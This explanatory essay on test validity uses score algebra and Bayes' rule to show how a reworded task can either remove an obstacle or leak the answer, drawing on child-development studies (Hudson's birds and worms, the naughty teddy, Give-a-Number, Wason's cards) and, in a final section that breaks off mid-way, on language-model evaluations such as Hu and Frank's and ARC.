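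If the test is meant to measure whether children understand numerical difference as a relation, the "won't get" question is a poor one, because its answer, two leftover birds, is a quantity. A child who answers correctly might also understand the relation, but the answer doesn't show it. The "more" question isn't much better. Children can fail it because of its wording and, if Nunes and Bryant are right, can pass it by thinking about the birds that won't get worms.

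A teacher might also want to know whether a child will think of matching without a hint. The "won't get" question can't show this, because the story of the race already contains the hint.

Hudson wrote of "numerical differences", which can mean either the leftover birds or the relation between the two sets. This ambiguity is a large part of why his interpretation of the scores differs from Nunes and Bryant's. All three agree that the children could find the two leftover birds, but they disagree about whether that amounts to finding a difference.

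To test whether a child understands the relation, a tester could wait until he has said that there are two more birds than worms, then ask how many fewer worms there are than birds and see whether he answers at once or has to start counting again. Nunes and Bryant report that pupils who realise that two such statements mean the same thing do better on problems about relations.

Another way is to set a problem that gives the child nothing to count. In one of Nunes and Bryant's problems, Paul plays three games of marbles. He wins five, then wins six, then loses four, and the child has to say whether he ended up winning or losing, and by how many. Keeping three games in mind is a task demand of its own, so a wrong answer wouldn't prove much. But a child can't get to "he won seven" by counting leftovers, because the story contains no set of seven marbles. Some children protest that they can't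 answer without knowing how many marbles Paul had to begin with. Those children could still have correctly answered Hudson's question about how many birds won't get a worm.

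## Why the same scores fit two explanations

Hudson's kindergarten children scored 25% on the "more" question and 96% on the "won't get" question. Nearly all of them could find a difference if the "more" wording kept them from using an ability they had, but perhaps only a quarter could if the race in the "won't get" question gave them a method. Simple algebra shows that the scores fit both explanations exactly, and it shows what other result would distinguish them.

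### What goes into a score

Suppose some children in a class have the competence that a tester is interested in and the rest don't. Three numbers then determine the class's score:

- *c* is the share of children who have the competence.
- *h* is the chance that a child who has it passes.
- *f* is the chance that a child who lacks it passes.

Children with the competence contribute c × h to the score, and the others contribute (1 − c) × f:

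score = c·h + (1 − c)·f

If half the class can divide, 90% of those children pass, and 20% of the others pass by luck, the score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%. On a perfect test, all the children who can divide pass and none of the others do, so the score equals the share of the class that can divide. A task demand lowers the pass rate among children who can divide, and a surface cue raises the pass rate among those who can't.

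Medical researchers use the same equation. *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling for Estimating the Prevalence*, a paper on schizophrenia diagnoses in health databases, derives it for a diagnosis that is sometimes wrong. Here c is the prevalence of the disease, and h is the *sensitivity* of the test, the chance that a sick person tests positive. The *specificity*, the chance that a healthy person tests negative, is 1 − f. In educational testing, Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, call f "guessing" and 1 − h "slipping". "Guessing" is slightly misleading, because f covers every way of passing without the competence, including when a child follows a hint in the question.

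### Two stories about the kindergarten children

The two stories in this table are illustrations. Only the 25% and the 96% are Hudson's figures, and the other numbers are hypothetical.

| | Story A | Story B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children who can find a difference (c) | 96% | 25% |
| Chance that they pass the "more" question (h) | 26% | 100% |
| Chance that the others pass it (f) | 0% | 0% |
| Chance that children who can find a difference pass the "won't get" question (h) | 100% | 100% |
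| Chance that the others pass it (f) | 0% | about 95% |
| Score on the "more" question | 0.96 × 0.26 = 25% | 0.25 × 1 = 25% |
| Score on the "won't get" question | 0.96 × 1 = 96% | 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.95 = 96% |

In Story A, almost every child can find a difference, and exactly those children pass the "won't get" question. About three-quarters of them fail the "more" question because of the phrase "how many more than". In Story B, only a quarter of the children can find a difference, and they are the only ones who pass the "more" question. Almost all the others pass the "won't get" question because the race gives them a method.

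Story B needs a very high f, as rearranging the equation shows. If a tester knows h and f, the share with the competence is

c = (score − f) / (h − f)

Suppose every child who can find a difference passes the "won't get" question, so that h is 1. If the others picked "one", "two" or "three" at random, a third of them would be right about any one picture, and a score of 96% would still mean c is 94%. If half of the others passed, c would be 92%, and even if 90% of them passed, c would be 60%. So luck can't turn Story A into Story B. For that, the wording would have to help nearly every child who couldn't find a difference alone. That isn't far-fetched if a child can work out from the wording what to do with at most five birds and four worms, but it's a much stronger claim than saying a few children guessed.

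### Why each child's results don't settle it

An average can hide what individual records would show. Researchers disagreed over a case of this in Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method of estimating from a pupil's sequence of right and wrong answers whether the pupil has learned a skill. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2013) plots a curve along which the average error rate stays the same while the chance of guessing rises and the share of pupils who knew the skill at the start falls. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, replied that this isn't a real ambiguity, because under mild conditions the pupils' answers determine both numbers.

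Hudson's children also answered both kinds of question, so one might hope that a list of who passed what would decide between the stories. For 100 children, the list would look like this:

| Result | Story A | Story B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed both questions | 25, all able to find a difference | 25, all able to find a difference |
| Passed only "won't get" | 71, all able to | 71, none able to |
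| Passed only "more" | 0 | 0 |
| Passed neither | 4, none able to | 4, none able to |

Both explanations fit the same counts. They differ only on why 71 children passed the "won't get" question and failed the "more" question, and those children's answers don't show which explanation is right.

Many explanations between these two also fit the scores. Suppose 60 of the 100 children can find a difference. All 60 pass the "won't get" question, and 25 of them also understand the "more" question. The race helps 36 of the other 40 pass the "won't get" question. The totals are again 25 who pass both, 71 who pass only the "won't get" question (35 who can find a difference and 36 who can't), and 4 who pass neither.

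The same scores can fit two explanations because there are more unknowns than results. In *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* (2014), Ling, Pai and colleagues count the unknowns for two tests for latent tuberculosis, which no existing test detects perfectly. There are five: the share of people infected, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The two tests have four possible combinations of results, but the shares of people with each combination must add up to 100%, so only three of the shares are independent, which is too few to determine five unknowns.

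Ling and colleagues get round this by using evidence from earlier studies on at least two of the unknowns. The evidence has to suit the people tested, because vaccination can also cause a positive result on the older tuberculosis test, a skin test. For health workers in India, where babies get the vaccine once at birth, they assumed that 1% to 4% of uninfected people would wrongly test positive on the skin test. For health workers in Portugal, most of whom had been vaccinated after infancy, they assumed 35% to 45%. Nobody has a comparable estimate of f for the "won't get" question. To get one, a tester would need a group of children already known to be unable to find a difference, and the dispute is about which children those are.

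Testing more children wouldn't show which explanation is right. Gu and Xu demonstrated this with simulated answers to a ten-question test of two skills. Eight of the questions needed both skills, and this design allowed two different sets of estimates to fit the answers equally well. With 200 test-takers, one set put the chance of guessing the first question correctly at 17% and the other at 26%. With 100,000 test-takers, the estimates were 20% and 32%, and the two sets still fitted equally well.

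Testing different groups can sometimes separate the two explanations. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* describes a study that used two coronavirus tests on three groups: people with symptoms, people who had been exposed, and others. Each group adds three results but only one new unknown, its own infection rate, so the study has nine results for seven unknowns. This method doesn't suit Hudson's three age groups, because it assumes that h and f are the same in every group. In Story A, only 26% of the kindergarten children who can find a difference pass the "more" question. If that rate held at every age, no group could score above 26%, but Hudson's seven-year-olds scored 64%. Hudson's own explanation is that h rises as children get older and learn the phrase, and assuming a constant h would rule that out before looking at the evidence.

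### What one correct answer is worth

Suppose a kindergarten child passes the "won't get" question. How confident should the tester now be that this child can find a difference?

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a child who passed has the competence is the share of all passing children who have it. In Story A, 96 of the 100 children pass and all 96 can find a difference, so the tester can be certain that this child can too, or nearly certain, since some child will always pass a real test without the competence. In Story B, 96 children also pass, but only 25 of them can find a difference, so passing raises the chance that this child can from 25% to 25/96, or 26%.

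In symbols:

chance of competence after a pass = c·h / (c·h + (1 − c)·f)

The denominator is the score, and the numerator is the part of the score that comes from children with the competence. A pass is good evidence of competence when h, the chance that a child with it passes, is much larger than f, the chance that a child without it passes. In Story B, h is 100% and f is about 95%, so a pass raises the probability that a child can find a difference by only one percentage point.

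Failing the "more" question is just as uninformative in Story A. Of the 75 children who fail it, 71 can find a difference, so a failure lowers the tester's confidence that a child has this skill only from 96% to 95%. In Story B, the same failure proves that the child can't find a difference.

The tester can apply the same rule to the stories themselves. Suppose she starts out thinking A and B are equally likely, then sees a child pass the "won't get" question. The child had a 96% chance of passing under either story, so she should still think the stories are equally likely. Watching a thousand children take both of Hudson's questions shouldn't change her view either, because each combination of answers is as likely under A as under B.

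### What a third task adds

To tell the two stories apart, the tester needs a task on which they predict different results. The task should require the child to find a difference, but it should not use the phrase "how many more than" or a scenario that pairs things off. If all the children who can find a difference pass and all the others fail, 96% will pass in Story A and 25% in Story B.

With a gap that large, testing a few children gives strong evidence for one story over the other. Suppose the two stories start out equally likely. If one child picked at random passes, the odds become 96 to 25 in favour of Story A, a probability of 79%. If three pass in a row, Story A is about 57 times as likely as Story B. If the first child fails, Story B is about 19 times as likely as Story A.

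No real task is that clean, but the tester can allow for this by giving all three tasks to the same children. Suppose only 80% of the children who can find a difference pass the third task, and 10% of the others do. In Story A, the 71 children who passed only the "won't get" question do as well on the third task as the 25 who passed both, and about 80% of each group pass. In Story B, 80% of the 25 pass but only 10% of the 71. The tester doesn't have to know the 80% or the 10% beforehand. She only has to see whether the 71 do about as well as the 25 or much worse. (They might do slightly worse even in Story A, since children who already understand "how many more than" may be quicker in other ways.)

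Three tests of one competence involve seven unknowns. The tests have eight possible combinations of results, but the proportions of those combinations must add up to one, so only seven are independent, the same as the number of unknowns. Gu and Xu prove that a test needs at least three questions for each skill to determine the unknowns, and that three are enough for a single skill.

Hudson asked each child about eight pictures in each wording, far more than three questions, but the 16 questions don't count as separate tests. Gu and Xu's result assumes that, among children with the same competence, passing one question has no bearing on passing another. Yet a child who takes "how many more birds than worms" to mean "how many birds" will make that mistake with all eight pictures, and a child who finds the right answer by following the race once can do so every time. Ling and colleagues face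 the same difficulty with tuberculosis, because both of their tests measure the body's immune response to the bacterium and may give wrong results for the same people. Allowing for that adds two more unknowns. A ninth picture of birds and worms would therefore be of little use, but a task with different sources of error could distinguish between the two explanations.

### A third task for numerical difference

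Some obvious candidate tasks have flaws. Asking a child to fetch enough worms for every bird avoids the phrase but still prompts the child to pair birds with worms. Arii's instruction to make the dog's and the cat's candies the same avoids both the phrase and the pairing, but a child can follow it by trial and error.

Cheng and Kibbe (2025), in *What Kinds of Computations Can Young Children Perform Over Non-Symbolic Representations*, ruled out that possibility by hiding the amount. They told children that an animal had a "magic cup" that always added the same number of buttons. Children saw this cup turn one button into three and another animal's cup turn one into two, but they never saw inside either cup. They then saw two unequal sets of buttons and had to choose which cup would make them equal. The 99 American children in the two experiments, mostly aged four to six, found this harder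 than a version in which they saw the buttons go into the cups one group at a time. Those who worked out the hidden amounts could use them to make the sets equal.

In an earlier study by Kibbe and Feigenson, children of the same age did no better than chance when asked whether adding one or two objects had turned one object into three. This result seems to favour Story B, but Cheng and Kibbe suggest that part of the difficulty may come from having to remember the first set after it has changed.

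Offering only two choices also makes the result harder to interpret, because half of the children who guess will be right. If every child who could find a difference passed and the rest guessed, the scores on one such question would be 98% in Story A and 63% in Story B. If half of the able children also forgot the first set and guessed, the scores would be 74% and 56%. A gap of 71 percentage points in how many children could find a difference would then appear as a gap of 18 points in their scores.

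A better task would keep everything in view and allow only one choice. A dog has five candies and a cat has three, scattered so that they don't line up. Beside them are five closed bags, labelled with the numbers one to five. The tester says, "Give the cat one bag, so that they have the same." The child can't add candies one by one, has nothing to remember, and doesn't hear the word "more" or anything about pairs. A child who just gives the size of one of the sets would wrongly choose the bag marked five or three. A child choosing at random has a one in five chance of being right, and would get three such problems right less than 1% of the time. The tester should leave the bags closed until the end, so that the child doesn't learn from the results.

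Several things could still spoil it:

- A child might take the instruction to mean "give the cat the same as the dog has" and choose five. Arii's version with loose candies would be a good warm-up, since it shows whether the child understands what "the same" refers to.
- A child who can't read numerals would fail for the wrong reason. Pictures of candies on the bags would fix that, but if the candies were in neat rows the child could pick the picture that fills the gap.
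- A child who has just heard about the race might carry the matching over from it. Half the children should therefore get the bags before either of Hudson's questions.
- "So that they have the same" may itself be a hint. It suggests adding something to the smaller set, a cue that the "more" question lacks.

That last hint does no harm if c stands for the ability to work out how many candies the cat lacks, but it gives away part of the answer if c stands for a child's ability to think of the calculation unprompted.

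Nunes and Bryant could still object that two candies in a bag are a quantity, not a relation. A tester could test for the relation by telling the child that two opaque jars hold the same number of marbles, without saying how many. She would then drop five more into one jar and three into the other, and ask how the jars compare. The child couldn't count the marbles in either jar, though he might still match the five added marbles to the three. The calculation with c, h and f would be the same, but c would now be the share of children who understand the relation, which could be far smaller. The same kindergarten children might fit Story A when the tester asks about missing candies, and something close to Story B when she asks about "two more" as a relation.

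## How the question was tested for conservation, counting and card selection

Nobody gave Hudson's children a third task of this kind, but psychologists have investigated further with three other tests in which a new presentation raises scores. These are a test of whether moving objects changes their number, a counting test, and a logic puzzle for adults.

### The naughty teddy

A four-year-old who sees two rows of four counters, lined up and evenly spaced, usually agrees that both rows have the same number. If an adult then spreads one row out and asks again, many children this age say that one row now has more. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought such children lacked *conservation*, the knowledge that rearranging things leaves their number unchanged.

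In the mid-1970s, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suggested that the children were misreading the adult. Someone who says "Now watch" and stretches out a row seems to be interested in its length, so a child may think the next question is about length too. *Modeling the child's development of cardinality* (Cara, 1990) describes how they tested this. The experimenter introduced a naughty teddy bear that was liable to escape from its box and spoil the game. In one condition, the experimenter lengthened a row himself. In the other, he acted alarmed, took the teddy out of its box and swept it over a row, pushing the counters out of place. In both conditions, he then repeated his question in the same words.

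Of 80 children, 33 said the rows still had the same number after the adult moved the counters, and 54 said so after the teddy did. Every child did both versions, and the order made a difference. Among children who did the teddy version first, 80% passed it, compared with 55% of those who had just watched the adult stretch a row. In the version each child did first, 80% passed with the teddy and 35% with the adult, a wider gap than in the totals. Children who started with the adult may have decided that the game was about length and kept to that idea when the teddy appeared.

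Light, Buckingham and Robbins repeated the experiment with 60 children and found a smaller gap, about 30% against 17.5%. Several other teams also found that the teddy helped, some using rows of seven counters. Chris Moore and Douglas Frye also used seven counters but found no significant difference.

Light's team also worried that the children knew who was working the teddy, so they designed a version without it. Two children were about to play a game with pasta shells and had agreed that their containers held equal amounts. The experimenter pretended to notice that one container had a dangerously chipped edge and poured its shells into a wider one. In this version, 70% of the children said the amounts were still equal, compared with 5% in the standard version. This is good evidence that an adult's apparent purpose affects children's answers, but it doesn't show that the children who passed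 understood conservation.

### When the teddy really changes the number

Moore's objection, according to Save My Exams' *Development of Conservation (AQA GCSE Psychology)*, is that a child watching the teddy bear may not notice what happens to the counters. If so, many of the extra passes would be false positives, because the child would be repeating her earlier answer, "the same", only because she hadn't noticed a change.

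Distraction wouldn't have to be very common to produce McGarrigle and Donaldson's scores. If the 33 children who passed the standard version would also have passed with the teddy, and 21 of the other 47 didn't notice what the teddy had done and repeated their first answer, 54 children would have passed with the teddy, the same number as in the study.

McGarrigle and Donaldson also used rows that were unequal from the start, for which "the same" was wrong. With those rows, a tester can identify a child who always says "the same", but not one who repeats her first answer, because that answer is still correct after the counters have moved. To identify the second child, the tester has to change the rows so that her first answer becomes wrong.

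Moore and Frye did this in 1986 by actually changing the number of counters. This is a *negative control*, a version of a test in which following a surface cue would give the wrong answer. The table shows what different children should do if the rows start out equal.

| How the child answers | The teddy spreads out a row | The teddy takes a counter away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows that moving counters doesn't change their number, and watches what happens | Right | Right |
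| Doesn't notice what happened and repeats "the same" | Right | Wrong |
| Counts or matches the rows again | Right | Right |
| Goes by the length of the rows | Wrong | Depends on the lengths |

When the number really changed, children did worse with the teddy than with the adult. If the teddy had only cleared up a misunderstanding about what the adult meant, it shouldn't have made a real change harder to spot. This suggests the teddy made children more likely to say that nothing had changed, whether or not that was true.

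The comparison with the adult is needed because a child might fail the control by not noticing that a counter is missing, for example if she wasn't looking at that end of the row. But she could also miss it when the adult takes the counter, so this can't explain why children do worse when the teddy takes it.

The control doesn't show that all the extra passes were false. Some children may have watched the counters carefully and still needed the teddy to understand the question. To find them, a tester would give each child both versions and credit only those who say "the same" when the counters move and notice when the number changes. In a similar control for the pasta game, the experimenter could spill some of the shells while pouring.

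The same method would work with many reworded tests. The tester keeps the feature that may be revealing the answer but changes the question so that relying on it gives a wrong answer. With Hudson's birds, the tester could tell the story of the race and then ask how many birds *did* get a worm. A child who has only learned to count the leftover birds would say "two" instead of "three".

### Looking again

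A negative control detects only the shortcut it was designed for. For example, a child who recounts the counters gets both versions right without knowing that moving them doesn't change their number (third row of the table).

Cara thinks the teddy encourages this. It's natural to check for damage after an accident, and a child can easily compare two rows of four by counting or pairing them. When an adult calmly spreads out a row, there is no damage to check for, and the child has to see that the rows were equal before and that nothing the adult did could have changed that. On this view, the teddy makes the number problem easier as well as making the question clearer.

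The reasons children gave fit this account. In an experiment by Parrat-Dayan and Bovet, 23 of 39 children passed with the teddy, but only 13 of them could justify their answer, often by putting the scattered counters back in pairs. Neilson, Dockrell and McKechnie tested 128 children and found pass rates of 80% with the teddy and 34% with the adult. They then counted a pass only if the child also gave one of the reasons Piaget accepted, such as that nobody had added or taken anything away. The pass rate with the teddy fell to 25%, and the advantage over the standard version disappeared.

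This stricter scoring can also produce false negatives. The psychologist Charles Brainerd objected that a child can understand conservation without being able to explain it, and four-year-olds are not good at explaining things. But weak verbal skills don't easily account for a change in the kind of reason children gave. With the teddy, 75% of the reasons were that someone could put the counters back as they had been. With the adult, 30% were of that kind, and 54% were that the counters were still the same ones, with none added or removed.

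To find out whether children were looking again, a tester could cover both rows as soon as the teddy had struck. A child who understands conservation and saw what the teddy did would not need to look again, but one who relies on recounting the rows would have to guess.

There is also reason to doubt that misreading adults is the whole problem, because children master conservation of substance, weight and volume at different ages, about two years apart. If they mainly had to learn to ignore an adult's distracting behaviour, they should improve on all three at about the same time, since the adult behaves the same way in each test. Dockrell, Campbell and Neilson suggested that children look to the adult's behaviour for clues when they are unsure of the concept. If so, children do misread the adult, but partly because they don't yet understand conservation.

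### Can children count before they can hand over five toys?

In a test called Give-a-Number, a child sits in front of a pile of toys and a puppet asks for a certain number of them. Many two- and three-year-olds who can recite the numbers to six or higher will correctly hand over one toy, or perhaps two or three, but grab a handful when the puppet asks for five. They don't seem to know that counting is a way to find out how many things there are.

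Rochel Gelman and others have argued that such children understand counting but fail because of the task's other demands. A child has to remember the number, count while picking up toys, and stop at the right moment. If these demands are the problem, the same children should succeed on a task without them.

Le Corre and colleagues tested 50 children aged two to four, all of whom could count to at least six. Fifteen passed Give-a-Number, meaning they could hand over any number up to six. The researchers also gave the children a simpler task that didn't require them to remember a number or assemble a set. They held up cards with one to eight stickers and asked, "What's on this card?"

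All 15 children who had passed Give-a-Number also showed with the cards that they understood counting, but only 4 of the 35 who had failed it did. Many of the other 31 could count the stickers correctly but didn't use the result. On cards with four or more stickers, the children who had passed Give-a-Number gave the matching number after a correct count 99% of the time, while children who could hand over at most two toys almost never did. Such a child might count five apples correctly and then give a different number when asked what was on the card.

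The mistakes on Give-a-Number also suggest that memory wasn't the main problem. When a child handed over the wrong number of toys and then counted them correctly, the experimenter reminded her how many the puppet wanted and asked her to fix it. Of the children who had passed the test as a whole, 7 out of 10 always changed the set in the right direction, while 11 of the 19 who had failed never did. Most often they left the toys as they were and insisted that they had given the right number.

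The previous section showed that children who pass only the easier of two tests are the ones whose results fit either explanation. The size of that group varies greatly between these experiments:

| Easier version | Failed both versions | Passed only the easier version | Passed both versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naughty teddy (Light and colleagues) | about 66% | about 17% | about 17% |
| Chipped container (Bovet and colleagues) | 19% | 56% | 25% |
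| "What's on this card?" | 62% | 8% | 30% |

Bovet, Parrat-Dayan and Deshusses-Addor had followed the same procedure as in the pasta game, and more than half of their children passed only that version. With the cards, the ambiguous group is 4 children out of 50, so there isn't much of a rise in scores left to explain.

Gelman had reported much better results with a similar card task. About 80% of her children around age three met her standard, while only 20% of Le Corre's children of that age showed that they understood counting. Gelman prompted the children on every card and helped them count by pointing, so her version may have removed obstacles that remained in his.

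### A puppet that makes mistakes

To settle the question, Le Corre's team made the task even easier. An experimenter asked a puppet to put six, seven or eight toy elephants in a small bin. The puppet counted aloud as it dropped them in, and the child only had to say whether the puppet had put in the right number. The puppet put in seven when asked for seven, but five when asked for six and nine when asked for eight.

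The two wrong counts controlled for children's tendency to say yes. A child who always agrees with the puppet gets one answer in three right, and this was the most common pattern among children who had failed Give-a-Number.

The researchers acknowledged that the task could give false positives. A child might pass by checking whether the puppet's last word matched the experimenter's, without knowing that either word had anything to do with the number of elephants. But it's hard to see why a child who understood counting would fail, so failure on this task is much more informative than failure on Give-a-Number.

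The 13 children who had passed Give-a-Number got 88% of the puppet questions right. The 24 who had failed it got 52% or 53%, depending on how many toys they could hand over, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The groups were about the same age, so maturity doesn't explain the gap.

Give-a-Number underestimated a few children. Six of the 24 who had failed it answered their first three puppet questions correctly, but about three would have done so by guessing, and one of the six made mistakes in a second round. Some of the six probably had the competence, as did some of the four who had succeeded only with the cards, and Gelman's explanation is right for those children.

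Average scores by age would have hidden this. Some three-year-olds nearly always succeeded and others mostly guessed. As a group, they got 63% of the puppet questions right, which is better than chance, and that average alone might suggest that three-year-olds partly understand counting.

### Five peaches for the frog

Two counting tasks could still agree because both are hard for the same irrelevant reason, so a task that doesn't involve counting is a better check. Barbara Sarnecka and Susan Gelman had already used one in a 2004 experiment. They showed children pictures of snacks for a frog and a lion, put the pictures away and asked, "Frog has five peaches. Does Lion have five, or six?" A child who knew whether the two snacks were the same could work out the answer without counting. But children who failed Give-a-Number did badly on this too. Sarnecka and Gelman attributed this to the task's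 demands on attention and memory, and predicted that these children would do as well as the others on an easier version.

In *The Idea of an Exact Number*, Sarnecka and Wright (2013) tested that prediction with 51 children aged two to four. In half the trials, they left the pictures in view while asking the question. Before asking it, they checked that the child could tell whether the animals' snacks were the same. They discarded the trial if she couldn't, so that not noticing the missing peach didn't count as a failure.

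The prediction was wrong. Leaving the pictures in view raised the share of correct answers from 67% to 80%, so having to remember them had made the task harder. But this helped children who passed Give-a-Number at least as much as those who failed it. Across both versions, those who passed got 85% right and those who failed got 59%, and every child who passed did better than every child who failed. Adding age to the analysis made almost no difference.

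Sarnecka and Wright suggest a simpler explanation than early understanding for why children got 59% right when guessing gives 50%. A child who has just agreed that the snacks are "the same" may tend to repeat the number word she has just heard, and to choose the other one when the snacks are different. She could do this without knowing what the words mean.

The children who did well might also have used a shortcut, such as judging by eye whether the lion's row looked more like five or six. Sarnecka and Wright doubt this, because children of that age usually can't tell five from six that accurately by eye, and many can't estimate such numbers at all until about six months after learning to count. Their results cover only the numbers five and six. Even so, mostly the same children succeed at handing over toys, naming what is on a card, checking a puppet and comparing snacks, although these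 tasks make quite different demands. A lack of understanding among the other children explains this better than a separate obstacle in each task.

### Wason's cards

In the 1960s, the British psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that adults find surprisingly hard. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards do you need to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"?

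The answer is E and 7. Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other would make the rule false, and only E and 7 could be such a card. Turning over the 4 can't show the rule is false, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant on its other side. Few adults get this right, and many choose E and 4, or just E.

Most adults do solve a version about drinking. Each card now stands for a person in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the task is to find out whether anyone is breaking it. The cards match up as follows:

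| Letters and numbers | People in a bar | Turn it over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E (a vowel) | Drinking beer | Yes |
| K (not a vowel) | Drinking cola | No |
| 4 (even) | Aged 22 | No |
| 7 (odd) | Aged 16 | Yes |

Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *No interpretation without representation*, note that changing the content of the card selection puzzle changes people's performance systematically. There is a strong argument that the version with letters and numbers poses a different problem from the reworded version. If so, the change in performance doesn't show that letters and numbers hide an ability adults have to reason perfectly well about "if".

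The two rules have different logic, even though the table matches their cards one to one. The vowel rule describes what is on the cards, so an odd number behind the E would make it false. The beer rule sets what people are permitted to do. A 16-year-old drinking beer would break it, but it would still be true that beer drinkers must be over 19.

In the letter version, the solver has to realise that she should look for a card that would prove the rule false, and then work out what that card would look like. In the bar version, the instructions tell her to look for someone breaking the rule, and she already knows what under-age drinking is. The new version may therefore have supplied the step that people miss in the old one.

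Leda Cosmides tested this in 1989 by reversing a rule. She described an imaginary tribe in which only men with a facial tattoo were allowed to eat cassava root. The reversed rule was "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." As a statement of fact, this is false only if some tattooed man eats something else, so the logical choices are the man with a tattoo and the man eating another food. Someone looking for cheats would instead choose the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. Most people chose those two. The reversed rule works as a negative control because looking for cheats, which gives the right answer in the bar, is a mistake here, at least by the formal logic of "if".

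Psychologists disagree about where the habit comes from. Cosmides thinks people have an evolved ability to spot those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Cheng and Holyoak (1989) criticised her theory in *On the natural selection of reasoning theories*; they think people learn general rules for reasoning about permission, which also cover cases where nobody is cheating. On either account, success in the bar is good evidence that adults can work out who might be breaking a rule, but poor evidence that they can work out what would prove a general statement false.

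A fairer test of whether letters and numbers hide that second ability would keep the bar but replace the drinking law with a factual claim. Suppose a barman claims that everyone drinking beer tonight is over 30, and the cards show beer, cola, 45 and 25. A 25-year-old drinking beer would break no law but would prove him wrong. If most people turned over the beer and the 25, this would show that they had the ability and that the letters and numbers had hidden it. If they went back to choosing the beer and the 45, their success with the drinking law would have depended on looking for someone who was breaking it.

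## When an AI system passes only after the test is presented differently

A tester can change a question for a language model in more ways than Hudson could for children. She can reword the prompt, offer answers to choose from, read the probabilities inside the model instead of asking the question, or change the software that controls what is kept in the model's memory. Any of these can turn a fail into a pass, but the improvement alone fits two explanations, as it did with the birds and worms. Listing what each change removed and what it may have added helps in choosing between them.

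### Two ways to ask about grammar

In 2024, Hu and Frank tested 13 models using different ways of asking. The models, all now far behind the best, ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They had been trained only to predict text, with no further training in answering questions.

One task was to tell "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The researchers checked whether the model gave the correct sentence the higher probability. They also showed it both sentences in a prompt and asked which was more grammatically correct, "1" or "2". They presented the sentences in both orders, so a model that always favoured "1" would score 50%.

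To answer the prompt correctly, a model has to give the right sentence a higher probability, interpret the question and match the sentence to a number. Comparing the sentences' probabilities directly requires only the first of these. Hu and Frank found that models generally did better on the direct comparison. When prompted for an answer, models from two of the five families did little better than guessing.

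Hu and Frank were more interested in which models task demands affected most. Because these demands hurt younger children more than older ones, they predicted that the gap between the two methods would be larger for smaller models. They found this both for grammar (p = 0.046) and for predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005). The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if size made no difference to the gap, so the evidence is fairly weak for grammar and stronger for word prediction. They also tested one model at ten points during its training. At one stage, it predicted the last word well when they read its probabilities but still did much worse when they asked it for the word.

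The grammar test is a fairly clear example of removing an obstacle. A model that guesses would score 50% under either method. The two sentences in each pair are also nearly identical, so their probabilities can't differ much for reasons unrelated to grammar.

### Choosing an answer or writing one

Hu and Frank's other comparison is harder to interpret. They either had the models write an answer or checked which answer on a list the models gave the highest probability. Some problems were digit puzzles. Others were trick questions such as this one: a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? The correct answer is $1.50, but the tempting one is $3, which comes from reading "$10 more than the coat" as "$10", much as De Corte's five-year-olds read "six more apples than Pete" as "six apples".

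Offering a model a choice between the right answer and a tempting wrong one removes some obstacles to passing. Without the choice, a model might assign the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one and still write a third answer that is more probable than either. But the choice also supplies the right answer, so models that lack the competence pass more often too.

On the trick questions, the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. The smaller ones slightly preferred the correct answers to the tempting ones, but preferred other, odd answers to both. A small model could therefore pass a two-way choice between the correct and tempting answers without being any closer to solving the problem. This was also the only one of the four tasks in which the link between model size and the gap wasn't statistically significant. The link was significant for the digit puzzles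 (p = 0.009), which offered more than two options, but guessing could still explain part of the gap.

Multiple-choice questions are not always easier for models. Hu and Frank cite an experiment by West and colleagues in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing them, and suggest that this was because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) complicates even the grammar result. The researchers tested 21 models and found that both methods now gave high accuracy, so the question itself was much less of an obstacle. But if a model's answers came from the probabilities it assigns to sentences, they should match those probabilities better than they match a similar model's. The researchers found no evidence that they did. The two methods may therefore draw on partly different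 knowledge, even in a model that passes both.

### Grids of colours and grids of digits

A change of format can also replace one kind of difficulty with another. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a benchmark of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People see the colours, but the AI systems that did well on ARC got rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% with the digits. At the end of 2025, no model did nearly as well with the pictures.

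When an ARC puzzle is presented as digits instead of coloured squares, a model doesn't have to interpret an image. ARC wasn't designed to test vision, and a model that can't tell where one square ends and the next begins will fail a picture puzzle however well it reasons. But unlike colours, digits have an order and can be added, so a model given digits can use rules that no one looking at the picture would think of.

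Mitchell's group asked the models to state the rule in words as well as produce the final grid. According to their full paper, accuracy fell sharply when the models got pictures, but many of the rules they stated were still the intended ones. The models had often worked out the puzzle and then failed to draw the answer correctly. For those puzzles, the low score with pictures was a false negative, and the researchers could show this without changing the puzzle.

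### Writing out a thousand moves

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that the reasoning models of the time, trained to write out a long train of thought before answering, failed completely once puzzles became complex enough. The best-known puzzle in the paper was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

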